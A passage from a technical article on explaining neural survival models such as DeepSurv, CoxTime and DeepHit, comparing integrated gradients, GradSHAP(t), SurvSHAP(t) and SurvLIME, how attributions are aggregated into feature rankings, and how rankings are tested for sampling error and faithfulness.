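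The integrated gradients add up to −0.612, the difference between this patient's predicted survival (20.7%) and the prediction for an average patient (81.9%). Gradient times input adds up to only −0.405 because it multiplies the marker's whole distance from the average by the slope at the patient's value, where predicted survival barely changes with the marker.

### When the order changes over time

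Integrated gradients average the slope over many points, and H · S differs from point to point. For DeepSurv, the attribution is

−(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ H · S · ∂g/∂xⱼ dα,

with H, S and the slope of g taken at each point on the path. If g is linear, its slopes are constant and the same integral of H · S multiplies every feature, so the order still can't change. With a curved g it can, as it does for the same patient. Attributions are in percentage points.

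| H₀ | Survival, reference patient | Survival, patient | Age | Tumour size | Blood marker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 98.0% | 85.4% | −2.1 | −5.7 | −4.8 |
| 0.2 | 81.9% | 20.7% | −9.4 | −25.0 | −26.8 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.04% | −4.2 | −11.1 | −21.5 |

Early in follow-up, H is small along the whole path, and H · S is largest near the patient, where the marker's effect has levelled off. Late in follow-up, H · S is largest near the reference patient, where the marker's effect is steep. Tumour size therefore ranks first early on and the marker later, even though the network has proportional hazards. SmoothGrad's ranking can also change over time because it averages over noisy copies with different values of H · S. Explaining g instead of S removes this time dependence. Integrated gradients then give 0.30 for age, 0.80 for tumour size and 0.96 for the marker at every time.

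In CoxTime, even the plain gradient can change its order. The score g(t, x) depends on time, so the slope of the survival curve is

∂S(t|x)/∂xⱼ = −S(t|x) · ∫₀ᵗ h(u|x) · ∂g(u, x)/∂xⱼ du.

The integral adds up the feature's slopes at all earlier times, each weighted by the hazard at that time. If one feature's effect fades while another's grows, their ranking can switch. When a feature's effect on the hazard reverses, its effect on survival generally reverses later, because the new effect must first outweigh the accumulated earlier effect. In the operation example, the effect on the hazard reversed at 3 months, but the survival curves didn't cross until 15 months.

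In DeepHit, the slope of predicted survival to a given month with respect to a feature is minus the sum of the slopes of the death probabilities up to that month. Each month's probability can respond differently to a feature, and the slopes for different features share no common factor.

### What zero means, and what the score's level means

Gradient times input always compares the patient with zero, and integrated gradients do so if the user chooses zero as the reference. Langbein and colleagues warn that a zero laboratory value may imply a specific medical condition. Suppose the log-risk score falls by 0.1 for each g/dL of haemoglobin, and the patient's haemoglobin is 13 g/dL, the same as the group average. In these units, gradient times input gives haemoglobin −1.3, which looks like strong protection even though the patient's value is average. Integrated gradients from zero would give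 the same result for a linear score. For a nonlinear score, they would also average slopes over haemoglobin levels too low to survive, where the network had no training data.

Standardising the features solves this, as it does for SurvLIME's products of coefficient and value. However, it sets each feature's zero at the average, which is less natural for a 0/1 feature. If 30% of patients have liver metastases, the zero corresponds to a value of 0.3, which no patient can have.

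Gradient times input has a further problem on the log-risk scale because it is supposed to divide up the score g(x), whose level is arbitrary. In the three-feature example, g(x) is 2.06 and the products add up to 1.24. Adding 5 to every patient's score raises g(x) to 7.06 but leaves the products unchanged, so they cannot be parts of g(x). Integrated gradients avoid this problem by dividing up g(x) − g(x̃), in which the constant cancels. In CoxTime, the arbitrary part of g is a function of time, so it doesn't change the slopes for the clinical features but would alter any attribution to time.

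### Shapley values and GradSHAP(t)

A single reference patient may be unrepresentative or, like the patient with 0.3 of a metastasis, impossible. GradSHAP(t) draws reference patients at random from the data and averages their integrated gradients:

E[(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ) · ∂f(t|x̃ + α(x − x̃))/∂xⱼ],

where the average is over reference patients x̃ and over values of α between 0 and 1. The attributions add up to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction for the reference patients. The endpoints are now real patients, but the points between them can still be artificial.

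GradSHAP(t) is an approximation to SHAP, which takes its rule for dividing a total from game theory. SHAP introduces the patient's values one feature at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages the changes over all possible orders. Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, applied this to the survival function at each time point:

φⱼ(t) = average over all orders of [e(t, M and j) − e(t, M)].

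M is the set of features that come before j in the order, and e(t, M) is the expected survival probability when only the values of the features in M are known.

For example, take a Cox model in which a patient's age doubles the hazard relative to a single reference patient and the tumour size quadruples it. If the reference patient's cumulative hazard is H₀ = 0.2, their survival is 81.9%. Changing only age to the patient's value lowers survival to 67.0%, changing only tumour size lowers it to 44.9%, and changing both lowers it to 20.2%. Age lowers survival by 14.8 points if it is changed first and by 24.7 points if it is changed second, so its SHAP value is the average, −19.8 points. Tumour size gets the remaining −41.9 points. Integrated gradients gives similar values, −20.6 points for age and −41.1 for tumour size.

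The two methods agree exactly when the output is a sum of separate effects of single features. A Cox model's log hazard has that form, but its survival curve does not, which is why the effect of age depended on the tumour. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves that moving from the log hazard to the hazard or the survival function creates interactions between features, even in a Cox model with no interaction terms. SHAP and integrated gradients give each feature a single attribution, so they have to split these interactions among the features, and they split them differently.

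SHAP's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. With 20 features there are about a million possible sets M, so Krzyziński and colleagues sample the orders or use a weighted regression. GradSHAP(t) needs one gradient calculation for each combination of reference patient and point on the path, or 500 per explained patient with the package's defaults of 10 reference patients and 50 points. In simulations with DeepSurv, CoxTime and DeepHit, Langbein and colleagues found GradSHAP(t) faster than SurvSHAP(t), particularly with many features. Its attributions added up to the right total about as accurately as SurvSHAP(t)'s, but this doesn't test whether the total was divided correctly among the features.

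Langbein and colleagues also explained a DeepHit network, trained on 1,239 samples, that predicted survival with brain tumours from tissue images and four other features. For one 43-year-old man, predicted survival was above average at first and below it later. GradSHAP(t) assigned a positive contribution throughout to a mutation in an IDH gene, which is associated with a better prognosis, and a negative contribution to the tissue image. Langbein and colleagues suggest that the mutation's diminishing effect helped to bring his predicted survival below average, but a contribution on the survival scale can shrink late in follow-up even if the effect on the hazard is constant.

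Averaging over reference patients can also make a feature's attribution change sign even though its effect on the hazard always has the same sign. For example, a Cox model might have one feature, which triples the hazard for each standard deviation increase. The patient has the average value of this feature, and the two reference patients are one standard deviation above and below it.

| H₀ | Survival, patient | Survival, high-risk reference | Survival, low-risk reference | GradSHAP(t) attribution |
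| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 81.9% | 54.9% | 93.6% | +7.7 points |
| 2 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 51.3% | −12.3 points |

Early on, the high-risk reference patient pulls the average predicted survival below that of the patient being explained. Later, the high-risk patient's survival is almost zero and can hardly fall further, while the low-risk reference patient's survival keeps the average up. SurvSHAP(t) gives the same values here.

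This may explain a result that Krzyziński and colleagues treated as practically zero. They fitted a Cox model to 1,000 simulated patients and counted how often a feature's SurvSHAP(t) curve was positive for more than 5% of the period examined and negative for more than 5%. They expected this never to happen in a Cox model, but the curves for the three continuous features changed sign in this way for 7.2%, 6.6% and 1.5% of patients. The curves for the two binary features never did. We would expect this pattern from the example, because reference patients can lie on both sides of a patient's value only if the feature has more than two values. In a survival forest trained on the same data, the curve for a feature with practically no effect changed sign for 48% of patients. A change of sign is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a reversal.

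### Two simulations with known effects

Langbein and colleagues tested the gradient methods on simulated data, where they knew the true effects. Each simulation had 10,000 patients, 9,500 for training and 500 for testing, and follow-up ended at time 7. They trained DeepSurv, CoxTime and DeepHit without tuning and plotted the attributions for two randomly chosen test patients.

In the first simulation the effects were constant:

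h(t|x) = 0.25 · t^1.5 · exp(1.7x₁ − 2.4x₂).

The feature x₁ was harmful, x₂ was more strongly protective, and x₃ had no effect. All three features came from a standard normal distribution. For all three networks and both patients, Grad(t) and SmoothGrad gave x₁ a negative effect on survival, x₂ a larger positive effect, and x₃ almost none.

The attribution curves were hump-shaped, as the factor H · S implies. This factor peaks when H reaches 1, which in the true model happens at time 3.8 for one patient and at 0.6 for the other, who had a much higher risk. The sizes of the attributions were less reliable than their signs. The true slope for x₂ peaks at 2.4 × 0.37, or 0.88, but the published plots for DeepHit show slopes no larger than about 0.3. DeepHit also had the worst Brier score of the three networks.

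The lower-risk patient had an x₁ of −0.435 and an x₂ of 0.116. Multiplying the gradient by the input turns the negative slope for x₁ into a positive attribution, because a low value of a harmful feature raises survival. In the true model, the plain gradient ranks x₂ first, but multiplying by the input ranks x₁ first, because 1.7 × 0.435 is more than 2.4 × 0.116. This simulation can't show whether it matters if the reference is zero or the average, because the features' true averages were zero.

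The second simulation had an effect that reversed:

h(t|x) = 0.15 · t^0.5 · exp(−3x₁ + 1.7x₂ − 2.4x₃ + 6x₁ · log t).

Here x₁ lies between 0 and 1, and a fourth feature has no effect. A high x₁ lowers the hazard until time 1.65, when −3 + 6 log t reaches zero, and raises it afterwards. Its effect on survival reverses later, at about time 2.1 for a patient with an x₁ of 0.5. Langbein and colleagues compare x₁ to a cancer drug that works well at first but loses its effect through resistance or accumulating side effects.

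| Network | Constant effects: C-index | Constant effects: Brier | Reversing effect: C-index | Reversing effect: Brier | Did Grad(t) show the reversal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSurv | 0.809 | 0.099 | 0.860 | 0.060 | no |
| CoxTime | 0.807 | 0.100 | 0.850 | 0.058 | yes |
| DeepHit | 0.809 | 0.142 | 0.805 | 0.095 | yes |

For CoxTime and DeepHit, Grad(t) and SmoothGrad showed that x₁ had a positive effect on survival at first and a negative effect later. DeepSurv could not represent this reversal. Its slope for x₁ is −H · S · ∂g/∂x₁, where H and S are always positive and ∂g/∂x₁ does not change over time for a given patient, so the slope's sign cannot change. The explanation was therefore faithful to DeepSurv but wrong about the effect of x₁ for part of the follow-up. DeepSurv nevertheless had the highest C-index and a Brier score almost as good as CoxTime's, so a user could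 not have detected this error from either measure.

GradSHAP(t) also recovered the main features of the second simulation for CoxTime. A low x₁ (0.194) raised one patient's predicted survival at later times relative to the average, while a high x₁ (0.753) lowered the other's. The feature with no effect received less than 1% of the total attribution in both patients. Langbein and colleagues suggest that CoxTime assigned part of the changing effect of x₁ to other features. Their plots can't establish this, because the contributions of x₂ and x₃ to survival would change over time even if CoxTime had learned the true hazard exactly.

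For DeepSurv, one feature's GradSHAP(t) contribution appears to fall from about +0.11 to −0.15 in the patient with the low x₁. The network did not learn this reversal, because DeepSurv's plain gradient cannot change sign. Users who want to know whether a network has learned a reversal should check Grad(t) as well as GradSHAP(t), preferably for many more than two patients.

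## How explanations of single patients are combined into one ranking

Explaining the prediction for every patient in a test set at one horizon produces a table of attributions, with a row for each patient and a column for each feature. To rank the features, researchers reduce each column to a single number and sort the results. The method they use to reduce the columns can reverse the order, even if every attribution is exact.

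### One table, several orders

Write φᵢⱼ for the attribution of feature j for patient i, and n for the number of patients. A common summary is the mean absolute attribution,

(1/n) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|,

which measures how strongly the feature affects a patient's prediction on average, whatever the direction. The signed mean,

(1/n) Σᵢ φᵢⱼ,

measures the net effect across the group, so positive and negative attributions cancel. The root mean square,

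√((1/n) Σᵢ φᵢⱼ²),

ignores direction too, but gives extra weight to large attributions. The median describes the patient in the middle of the group, and the interquartile range covers the middle half of patients. The radiotherapy study reported both. To get a mean rank, researchers sort each patient's features by |φᵢⱼ| and average each feature's position, so every patient counts equally however large their attributions are.

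Suppose there are ten patients and three features. Feature A has an attribution of 0.3 in all ten patients. Feature B has +0.5 in five and −0.5 in the other five. Feature C has 2.0 in one patient and 0 in the other nine.

| Summary | A | B | C | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean absolute value | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | B, A, C |
| Signed mean | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | A, C, B |
| Median | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | A, then B and C tied |
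| Root mean square | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.63 | C, B, A |
| Mean rank (1 is the top) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | B, A, C |

Feature C behaves like a rare but decisive mutation. On the log-risk scale, an attribution of 2.0 multiplies the carrier's hazard by 7.4, while A's 0.3 multiplies it by 1.35. C matters more to the carrier's doctor than A and B together, yet the mean absolute value and the mean rank both put it last. If C's attribution for the carrier doubled to 4.0, C would overtake A on the mean absolute value, but its median and its mean rank wouldn't change.

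How common a mutation must be to rank highly also depends on the summary statistic. If a share p of patients carry a mutation with an attribution of 2.0, its mean absolute value is 2p and its root mean square is 2√p. The mutation overtakes A when more than 15% of patients carry it if features are ranked by mean absolute value, more than 2.25% if they are ranked by root mean square, and more than half if they are ranked by median.

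A chart of each feature's ranks across patients keeps some of the information that an average loses. Krzyziński and colleagues plotted the share of patients for whom each feature ranked first, second and so on. In one of their simulations, the leading feature ranked first for 63 of 100 test patients and second for the other 37. For the ten patients above, such a chart would show C ranked first for 10% of patients and last for 90%.

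### When positive and negative attributions cancel

A signed mean is easiest to interpret for slopes, where the sign shows whether raising the feature would raise the predicted risk. If B's attributions are slopes, the network has learned that raising B raises the predicted risk for some patients and lowers it for others. This would happen if both low and high blood pressure were dangerous.

For contributions relative to a reference patient, the sign also depends on whether the patient's value is above or below the reference. Positive and negative contributions then cancel even if increasing the feature always moves the prediction in the same direction. With a linear score and an average reference patient, feature j contributes βⱼ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) for patient i, where βⱼ is the feature's coefficient and x̄ⱼ its average. The mean of these contributions over the patients used to compute x̄ⱼ is exactly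 zero for every feature, so a ranking by signed mean would reflect only rounding errors.

The attribution method also determines whether a feature's rarity affects its average score. Suppose a mutation adds 2.0 to a linear log-risk score and one patient in ten carries it. The slope is 2.0 for every patient, with or without the mutation, so the mean absolute gradient is 2.0. Gradient times input gives 2.0 for the carrier and 0 for the others, a mean of 0.2. Integrated gradients with an average patient as the baseline give 1.8 for the carrier and −0.2 for the others, a mean absolute value of 0.36.

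### Units, scaling and categories

A slope has units, so a ranking of features by slope depends on the units used. Suppose a log-risk score rises by 0.04 per year of age, by 0.5 per mg/dL of creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), and by 1.0 if the patient has had earlier treatment. Age has a standard deviation of 10 years and a range of 50 years. Creatinine has a standard deviation of 0.5 mg/dL, but its range is 10 mg/dL because one patient had kidney failure. One patient in ten has had earlier treatment, so that variable has a standard deviation of 0.3.

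| Scaling | Age | Creatinine | Earlier treatment | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original units | 0.04 | 0.50 | 1.00 | treatment, creatinine, age |
| Standard deviation of 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | age, treatment, creatinine |
| Range from 0 to 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | creatinine, age, treatment |

The score is the same function in all three rows. Scaling by range is fragile because it depends on the most extreme patients. If removing the patient with kidney failure cut creatinine's range from 10 to 3, its scaled slope would fall from 5.0 to 1.5 and age would rank first. Integrated gradients avoid this problem because they multiply the slope by the patient's difference from a reference patient, measured in the same units, as long as the reference patient stays the same.

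Categories cause a different problem, because their ranks can depend on how they are coded. Neural networks need numbers, so researchers usually turn a category into several 0/1 columns (one-hot coding), often omitting one category as the point of comparison. Suppose performance status grades 0, 1 and 2 add 0, 0.4 and 0.7 to the log-risk score, weight loss has a coefficient of 0.5, and features are ranked by the absolute size of their coefficients. If grade 0 is omitted, grades 1 and 2 have coefficients of 0.4 and 0.7, and grade 2 ranks first. If grade 1 is omitted instead, grades 0 and 2 have coefficients of −0.4 and 0.3, so weight loss ranks first and grade 2 last. Patients' predicted risks relative to one another are the same in both versions.

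Pachón-García and colleagues ranked the columns of a single feature separately. In their lung cancer data, two columns for performance status took the top two of seven places in a Cox model. For contributions, it is better to add up each patient's signed values across all of a feature's columns before taking the absolute value, which gives performance status a single place. Summing doesn't work for slopes, because the sum of the slopes for grades 1 and 2 doesn't correspond to any change a patient could undergo.

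Multiplying each coefficient by the patient's value doesn't solve the problem either, because the product is zero whenever that value is 0. Krzyziński and colleagues had to abandon this rule for a heart-failure dataset with binary features.

### Which patients count at which horizon

In DeepSurv, the slope of predicted survival is the slope of the log-risk score multiplied by −H · S. The mean absolute gradient at time t is therefore

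(1/n) Σᵢ Hᵢ(t) · Sᵢ(t) · |∂g(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ|,

so H · S acts as a weight on each patient. The weight is 0.37 at its peak, where H is 1, but only 0.09 at an H of 0.1 and 0.0005 at 10. The group average is mostly an average over patients with a cumulative hazard near 1 at that horizon, and different patients reach this point at different times.

If the score is linear, every patient has the same slopes, so the weights don't affect the feature ranking. But suppose the network has learned different slopes for two equally large groups. Low-risk patients have a hazard of 0.02 per month, with slopes of 0.6 for age and 0.2 for a tumour marker. High-risk patients have a hazard of 0.2 per month, with slopes of 0.2 for age and 0.8 for the marker.

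| Horizon | Weight, low-risk | Weight, high-risk | Age | Tumour marker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 months | 0.090 | 0.368 | 0.064 | 0.156 |
| 15 months | 0.222 | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 50 months | 0.368 | 0.0005 | 0.110 | 0.037 |

In the combined ranking, the marker is first at 5 months, the two features tie at 15 months, and age is first at 50 months. However, the network has proportional hazards, and the order of the two features never changes for any single patient. By 50 months, the model predicts that almost all high-risk patients have died, so the combined ranking describes only the low-risk group.

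On the log-risk scale, all patients have equal weight, and the averages are 0.4 for age and 0.5 for the marker at every horizon. On the cumulative hazard scale, each patient is weighted by H, so a high-risk patient counts ten times as much as a low-risk one at every horizon. The resulting ranking is constant over time, but it mainly describes the high-risk group.

The same weighting complicates comparisons between hospitals. If one hospital has sicker patients than another, the same network can produce different one-year feature rankings for the two, even though it makes the same prediction for identical patients.

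### Combining attributions over time

Some researchers avoid choosing a horizon by combining each patient's attributions over the whole follow-up. Krzyziński and colleagues integrate the absolute attribution,

∫ |φⱼ(t)| dt,

from time 0 to the last observed event. Langbein and colleagues first convert the attributions at each time point into shares that add up to 100%, and then average the shares over time:

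(1/m) Σₜ ( |φⱼ(t)| / Σₖ |φₖ(t)| ), where m is the number of time points.

The integral over follow-up and the average share can rank features differently. Suppose feature A contributes 0.01 and feature B 0.03 in the first half of follow-up, and A contributes 0.20 and B 0.10 in the second half. The integral ranks A first, in the ratio 21 to 13, but the average share ranks B first, with 54% against 46%. This is because converting to shares gives the early period as much influence as the later one, even though neither feature makes much difference to survival early on.

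Integrating also changes how much each patient counts. In the example with two risk groups, the weights H · S add up over 60 months to 16.9 for a low-risk patient and 5.0 for a high-risk one, whose survival curve soon reaches zero. Age therefore ranks first. With unlimited follow-up and a constant hazard, a patient's total weight would equal their expected survival time, which is 50 months in the low-risk group and 5 in the high-risk group.

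The integral of a feature's attributions has a more concrete meaning without the absolute value. The area under a survival curve up to 60 months is the number of months the patient can expect to live during that period, so the signed integral is the feature's contribution, in months, to the difference from the reference. If an operation raises the risk at first and lowers it later, the signed integral offsets the early losses against the later gains, whereas the absolute version adds them together.

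Time can also belong to the network's inputs. Mamandipoor, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, trained a network on patients' first 12 hours in intensive care. It predicted whether they would later need renal replacement therapy, in which a machine takes over the work of the kidneys. This was a yes/no classifier, not a survival model, but researchers could combine attributions in the same way for a survival network with hourly inputs. Integrated gradients gave each feature an attribution for every hour u, and the importance score was

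(1/n) Σᵢ |Σᵤ φᵢⱼ(u)|.

The inner sum is the contribution of a feature's entire 12-hour record to one patient's prediction. If a patient's creatinine values contribute +0.3 in the early hours and −0.3 in the later ones, creatinine counts as zero for that patient, whereas summing absolute values would give 0.6. The signed sum measures how much the creatinine record changed the prediction, and the absolute sum measures how strongly the network responded to creatinine at any hour. Anion gap, creatinine and ionised calcium were among the influential features in this study.

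Only 3.3% of the stays in the main cohort led to renal replacement therapy after the first 12 hours, so an average over all patients mainly describes people who never needed it. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (Rucks, Korlakov and colleagues, 2026) shows that feature importance can differ by outcome. Its networks, also classifiers, predicted death within seven days. In the first three weeks after the transplant, urea, creatinine and liver values were more important for patients who later died, while C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) and blood counts were more important for survivors. Only 93 of the 891 patients died within 100 days, so a ranking that weighted all patients equally would mainly describe survivors.

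### A network with one order for everyone

Averaging over patients is pointless if the network can't give them different orders. Ofori-Minta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicogenomic Insights for Progression-Free Survival in Prostate Cancer*, trained DeepSurv on clinical features and 27 genes, using data from 494 patients, 93 of whose cancers progressed. They scaled numeric features by range, one-hot coded the categories, and ranked the features by mean absolute gradient. Their tuning procedure selected a network with one hidden layer containing a single node. Such a network computes

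g(x) = v · a(w·x + b) + c,

where w·x is a weighted sum of the features, a is a fixed curve, and v, b and c are constants. Its slope for feature j is

∂g/∂xⱼ = v · a′(w·x + b) · wⱼ.

Only wⱼ differs between features, and it is the same for every patient, so the features rank in the same order for every patient, by the size of their weights. The published scores were 0.677 for cancer status and 0.346 for a new tumour after initial treatment, so the network was about twice as sensitive to cancer status in every patient. It could not have learned, for example, that a gene matters only in older men.

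Ofori-Minta and colleagues emphasise four features that DeepSurv, a penalised Cox model and a survival forest all selected: cancer status, a new tumour, a history of treatment before surgery, and the gene MYH6. But because the curve a rises steadily, the single-node DeepSurv network orders patients by a weighted sum of their features, just as a Cox model does. Both models also learned from the same patients using the partial likelihood. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and the forest, which is a different kind of model.

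### Sampling error and the bootstrap

A ranking from a test set is an estimate of the ranking for all similar patients. Handayani, Chegodaev and colleagues (2025) made this estimate from very little data in *Identification of Key Genes Associated with Overall Survival in Glioblastoma Multiforme*. They trained DeepSurv on gene activity in 157 brain tumours and ranked 694 genes by the mean absolute gradient over the test patients. Their best C-index, 0.822, came from a split with 90% of patients in the training set, which leaves about 16 for testing, so each gene's score from that split is an average of about 16 absolute gradients.

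The list of 694 genes was already doubtful. It came from testing 29,128 genes one at a time and keeping those with a p-value below 0.05. If no gene were associated with survival, we would expect about 1,456 to pass by chance. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Handayani and colleagues support the ranking with survival curves for the ten top-ranked genes, with p-values from 0.006 to 0.04. But the screening had selected genes for low p-values in the same data, so the curves can't confirm the ranking.

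A bootstrap measures the sampling error. The analyst draws n patients at random, with replacement, from the n test patients, and keeps all of each patient's attributions together to preserve the relationships between features. The analyst then recomputes the ranking, repeats the procedure perhaps 1,000 times, and reports the range of positions that each feature occupies in 95% of the repetitions.

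The result can be calculated exactly for the ten patients at the start of this section. A's absolute value is 0.3 in every patient and B's is 0.5, so their mean absolute values are the same whichever patients are drawn. C's mean absolute value depends on how often the one carrier is drawn.

| Times the carrier is drawn | Probability | C's position by mean absolute value | C's position by root mean square |
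| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 35% | third | third |
| 1 | 39% | third | first |
| 2 | 19% | second | first |
| 3 or more | 7% | first | first |

With ten patients, C could plausibly hold any position by mean absolute value. By root mean square, it ranks first in 65% of the repetitions and last in the rest. Root mean square is the summary most sensitive to a rare mutation, so its ranking also depends heavily on whether the sample includes a carrier.

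The bootstrap has to resample patients, not individual explanations. Rucks and colleagues had about 88,500 input sequences, but these were overlapping 14-day windows from only 891 patients. Treating them as independent would make the ranking look far more certain than it is. Pachón-García and colleagues averaged 100 LIME runs for each patient, which reduces the noise from random neighbours but doesn't add patients. Their three clinical test sets contained only 17, 21 and 14 patients. With 14 patients, a 94% confidence interval for a feature's median attribution runs from the fourth-lowest value to the fourth-highest, which is roughly as wide as the interquartile range. More patients would narrow the confidence interval but not the interquartile range, which describes how much patients differ.

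Confidence intervals for a feature ranking take little extra work to compute once the attributions exist. Mamandipoor and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of their test set to get confidence intervals for predictive performance, and they could have used the same samples to get intervals for the feature ranking.

A bootstrap can't add kinds of patients that the test set lacks. If 2% of patients carry a mutation, a test set of 16 has a 72% chance of containing no carriers, and resampling such a set will never produce one. The bootstrap also treats the trained network as fixed. For the single-node prostate network, every bootstrap sample would give the same order, even though retraining the network might change it.

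The glioblastoma network may have a similar problem. Its training used a learning rate of 0.00001 and at most about 450 updates. If the optimizer was Adam, whose steps are roughly the size of the learning rate, each weight moved by only about 0.005. By default, the software starts the weights of a network this size at random values between about −0.09 and 0.09. The gene ranking could then largely reflect those random values, and a bootstrap over test patients would not detect this.

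## Whether rankings match the model and one another

A bootstrap shows how much a ranking depends on the patients in the test set, but not whether the attributions are right. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes. Nobody has a list of correct attributions for a trained network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, and a wrong explanation can pass any of these tests.

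### Tests of faithfulness

One way to check an explanation method is to apply it to a model simple enough that the correct answer is known. *DynSHAP* (2026), which explains survival networks that use repeated measurements, checks its software on a linear model, where a feature's SHAP value is exactly its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average. This can expose programming errors, but a linear model lacks the thresholds and interactions that make networks hard to explain.

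Researchers can also simulate patients from a hazard they specify, train a network on them, and compare the ranking with the true effects. A mismatch may mean that the explanation is unfaithful to the network or that the network did not learn the true effects. In Langbein and colleagues' simulation, DeepSurv's gradients missed the reversing effect because the network had not learned it.

Local accuracy is the requirement that a patient's attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the reference prediction. Krzyziński and colleagues measure violations at each time point by

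σ(t) = √( E[(S(t|x) − Ŝ(t|x))²] / E[S(t|x)²] ),

where the averages are over patients and Ŝ is the survival probability that the explanation implies. For SurvSHAP(t), Ŝ is the average prediction plus the attributions, and σ was around 10⁻⁷. For SurvLIME, Ŝ is the surrogate's survival curve, and σ was much larger.

Local accuracy can't show whether the total was divided correctly among the features. In the earlier three-feature example, swapping the integrated gradients for age and the blood marker would reverse the ranking but leave the sum unchanged.

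For LIME, the usual measure is how well the surrogate fits the network's predictions for the neighbours. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and negative if the surrogate does worse than a constant. A good fit doesn't guarantee the right order. In the SurvLIME example, the missing intercept put tumour size above age, although the network responds more strongly to age. The surrogate's R² is still 0.91.

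Removal tests replace the top-ranked features with neutral values and measure how much the prediction changes. The result depends on the values chosen. For the patient in the three-feature example, the log-risk score changes as follows.

| Change to one feature | Age | Tumour size | Blood marker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace it with the average | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Raise it by 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.006 |

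Replacing features with the average favours integrated gradients, which rank the marker first. Raising them slightly favours the plain gradient, which ranks age first.

Removing features one at a time can also miss features that substitute for each other. If a network predicts high risk when either of two markers is raised, and a patient has both raised, replacing one value leaves the predicted risk unchanged. Replacing both lowers it, but if the markers are correlated with other features, the new combination of values may be one that no patient could have.

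Sometimes a removal test can't separate good rankings from bad ones. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), SHAP scored 0.620 on one tree-based model whether the test removed the top 3 features or the top 82, and LIME scored between 0.620 and 0.622.

In a variant called remove-and-retrain, researchers train a new model without the top features and measure how much accuracy falls. This avoids giving the original model inputs unlike its training data, but the new model can make up for a missing feature with a correlated one. The test therefore measures how much information the features carry, not how much the original model relied on them.

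Another check replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. If the ranking hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned. Gradient times input could fail this way on unscaled data, because a platelet count of 250,000 per microlitre gives a large product with almost any slope, while a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL gives a small one. Passing the check proves little, since an explanation can depend on the weights and still be wrong. A ranking may also fail because training barely moved the weights from their random starting values.

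### SurvSHAP(t) and SurvLIME on Cox models

Krzyziński and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated patients with five features, only two of which had a meaningful effect. They generated two datasets of 1,000 patients each, drawing the features from a sphere of radius 8 centred on zero in one dataset and on (4, −8, 2, 4, 2) in the other. For each dataset, they trained a Cox model on 900 patients and explained its predictions for the other 100.

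The model being explained was a Cox model, so they could get the correct feature ranking for each patient from the model itself. They ranked features by |βⱼxⱼ|, the absolute value of the coefficient times the patient's value for that feature. They compared this ranking with each method's using a version of Kendall's rank correlation that gives more weight to the top positions, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

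| Dataset | SurvLIME | SurvSHAP(t) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centred on zero | 0.763 | 0.917 |
| Centred elsewhere | 0.454 | 0.745 |

SurvSHAP(t) did better in both datasets, even though ranking features by |βⱼxⱼ| as the correct order should favour SurvLIME. SurvLIME's surrogate is a Cox model, so it would score 1 if it recovered the coefficients exactly. SHAP compares each patient with the average patient rather than with zero. In the off-centre dataset, the second feature has a coefficient of −0.15 and an average of −8, so it usually has the largest |βⱼxⱼ|. But exact SHAP values for the log-risk score would rank the fifth feature, with a coefficient of −0.1, first for about 37% of patients. Some of SurvSHAP(t)'s drop from 0.917 to 0.745 therefore comes from this difference in definition.

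The missing intercept may explain part of SurvLIME's larger drop. The average log-risk score in the off-centre dataset is about 1, so the group's Nelson–Aalen curve lies well above the Cox model's baseline at zero, and the surrogate's coefficients have to account for this offset. For a patient with features (4, −8, 2, 4, 1) and close neighbours, an offset of 1 gives the first and fourth features, which have no effect, products of coefficient and feature value of about 0.16 each. The fifth feature, which has an effect, gets only 0.11 and ranks below them.

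The correlations also depend on how each method orders the three features with almost no effect, an order no clinician would care about. But SurvLIME had trouble ranking the other features too. When Krzyziński and colleagues used it to explain a survival forest trained on the centred dataset, it put every feature in every position about equally often.

A similar difference appeared in real data from 299 patients with heart failure. For a Cox model, SurvLIME most often ranked serum sodium first, although shuffling sodium reduced the model's accuracy less than shuffling most of the other seven features. SurvSHAP(t) most often ranked age first, in line with the shuffling test. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because shuffling measures lost accuracy across the whole group, not what drove each patient's prediction.

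### A simulation with survival networks

Langbein and colleagues ran a similar comparison on survival networks. They simulated five features whose effects on the log hazard grew in magnitude by equal steps and alternated in sign, then combined each method's explanations for 300 test patients into a ranking. GradSHAP(t) and SurvSHAP(t) produced almost identical rankings that matched the simulated effects, while SurvLIME's ranking differed.

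The match between GradSHAP(t) and SurvSHAP(t) shows that the gradient approximation worked, but it doesn't independently confirm the ranking, since both methods estimate SHAP values. Their match with the simulated effects is more informative because it shows that the network learned the order of the effects and that both methods recovered it.

The test was easy, however, because ranking features by average slope or by average contribution gives the same order when all features have the same spread and the score is close to linear. The simulation therefore can't show which method would be right for a network with thresholds, rare mutations or features on very different scales.

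### Whether independent features favour some methods

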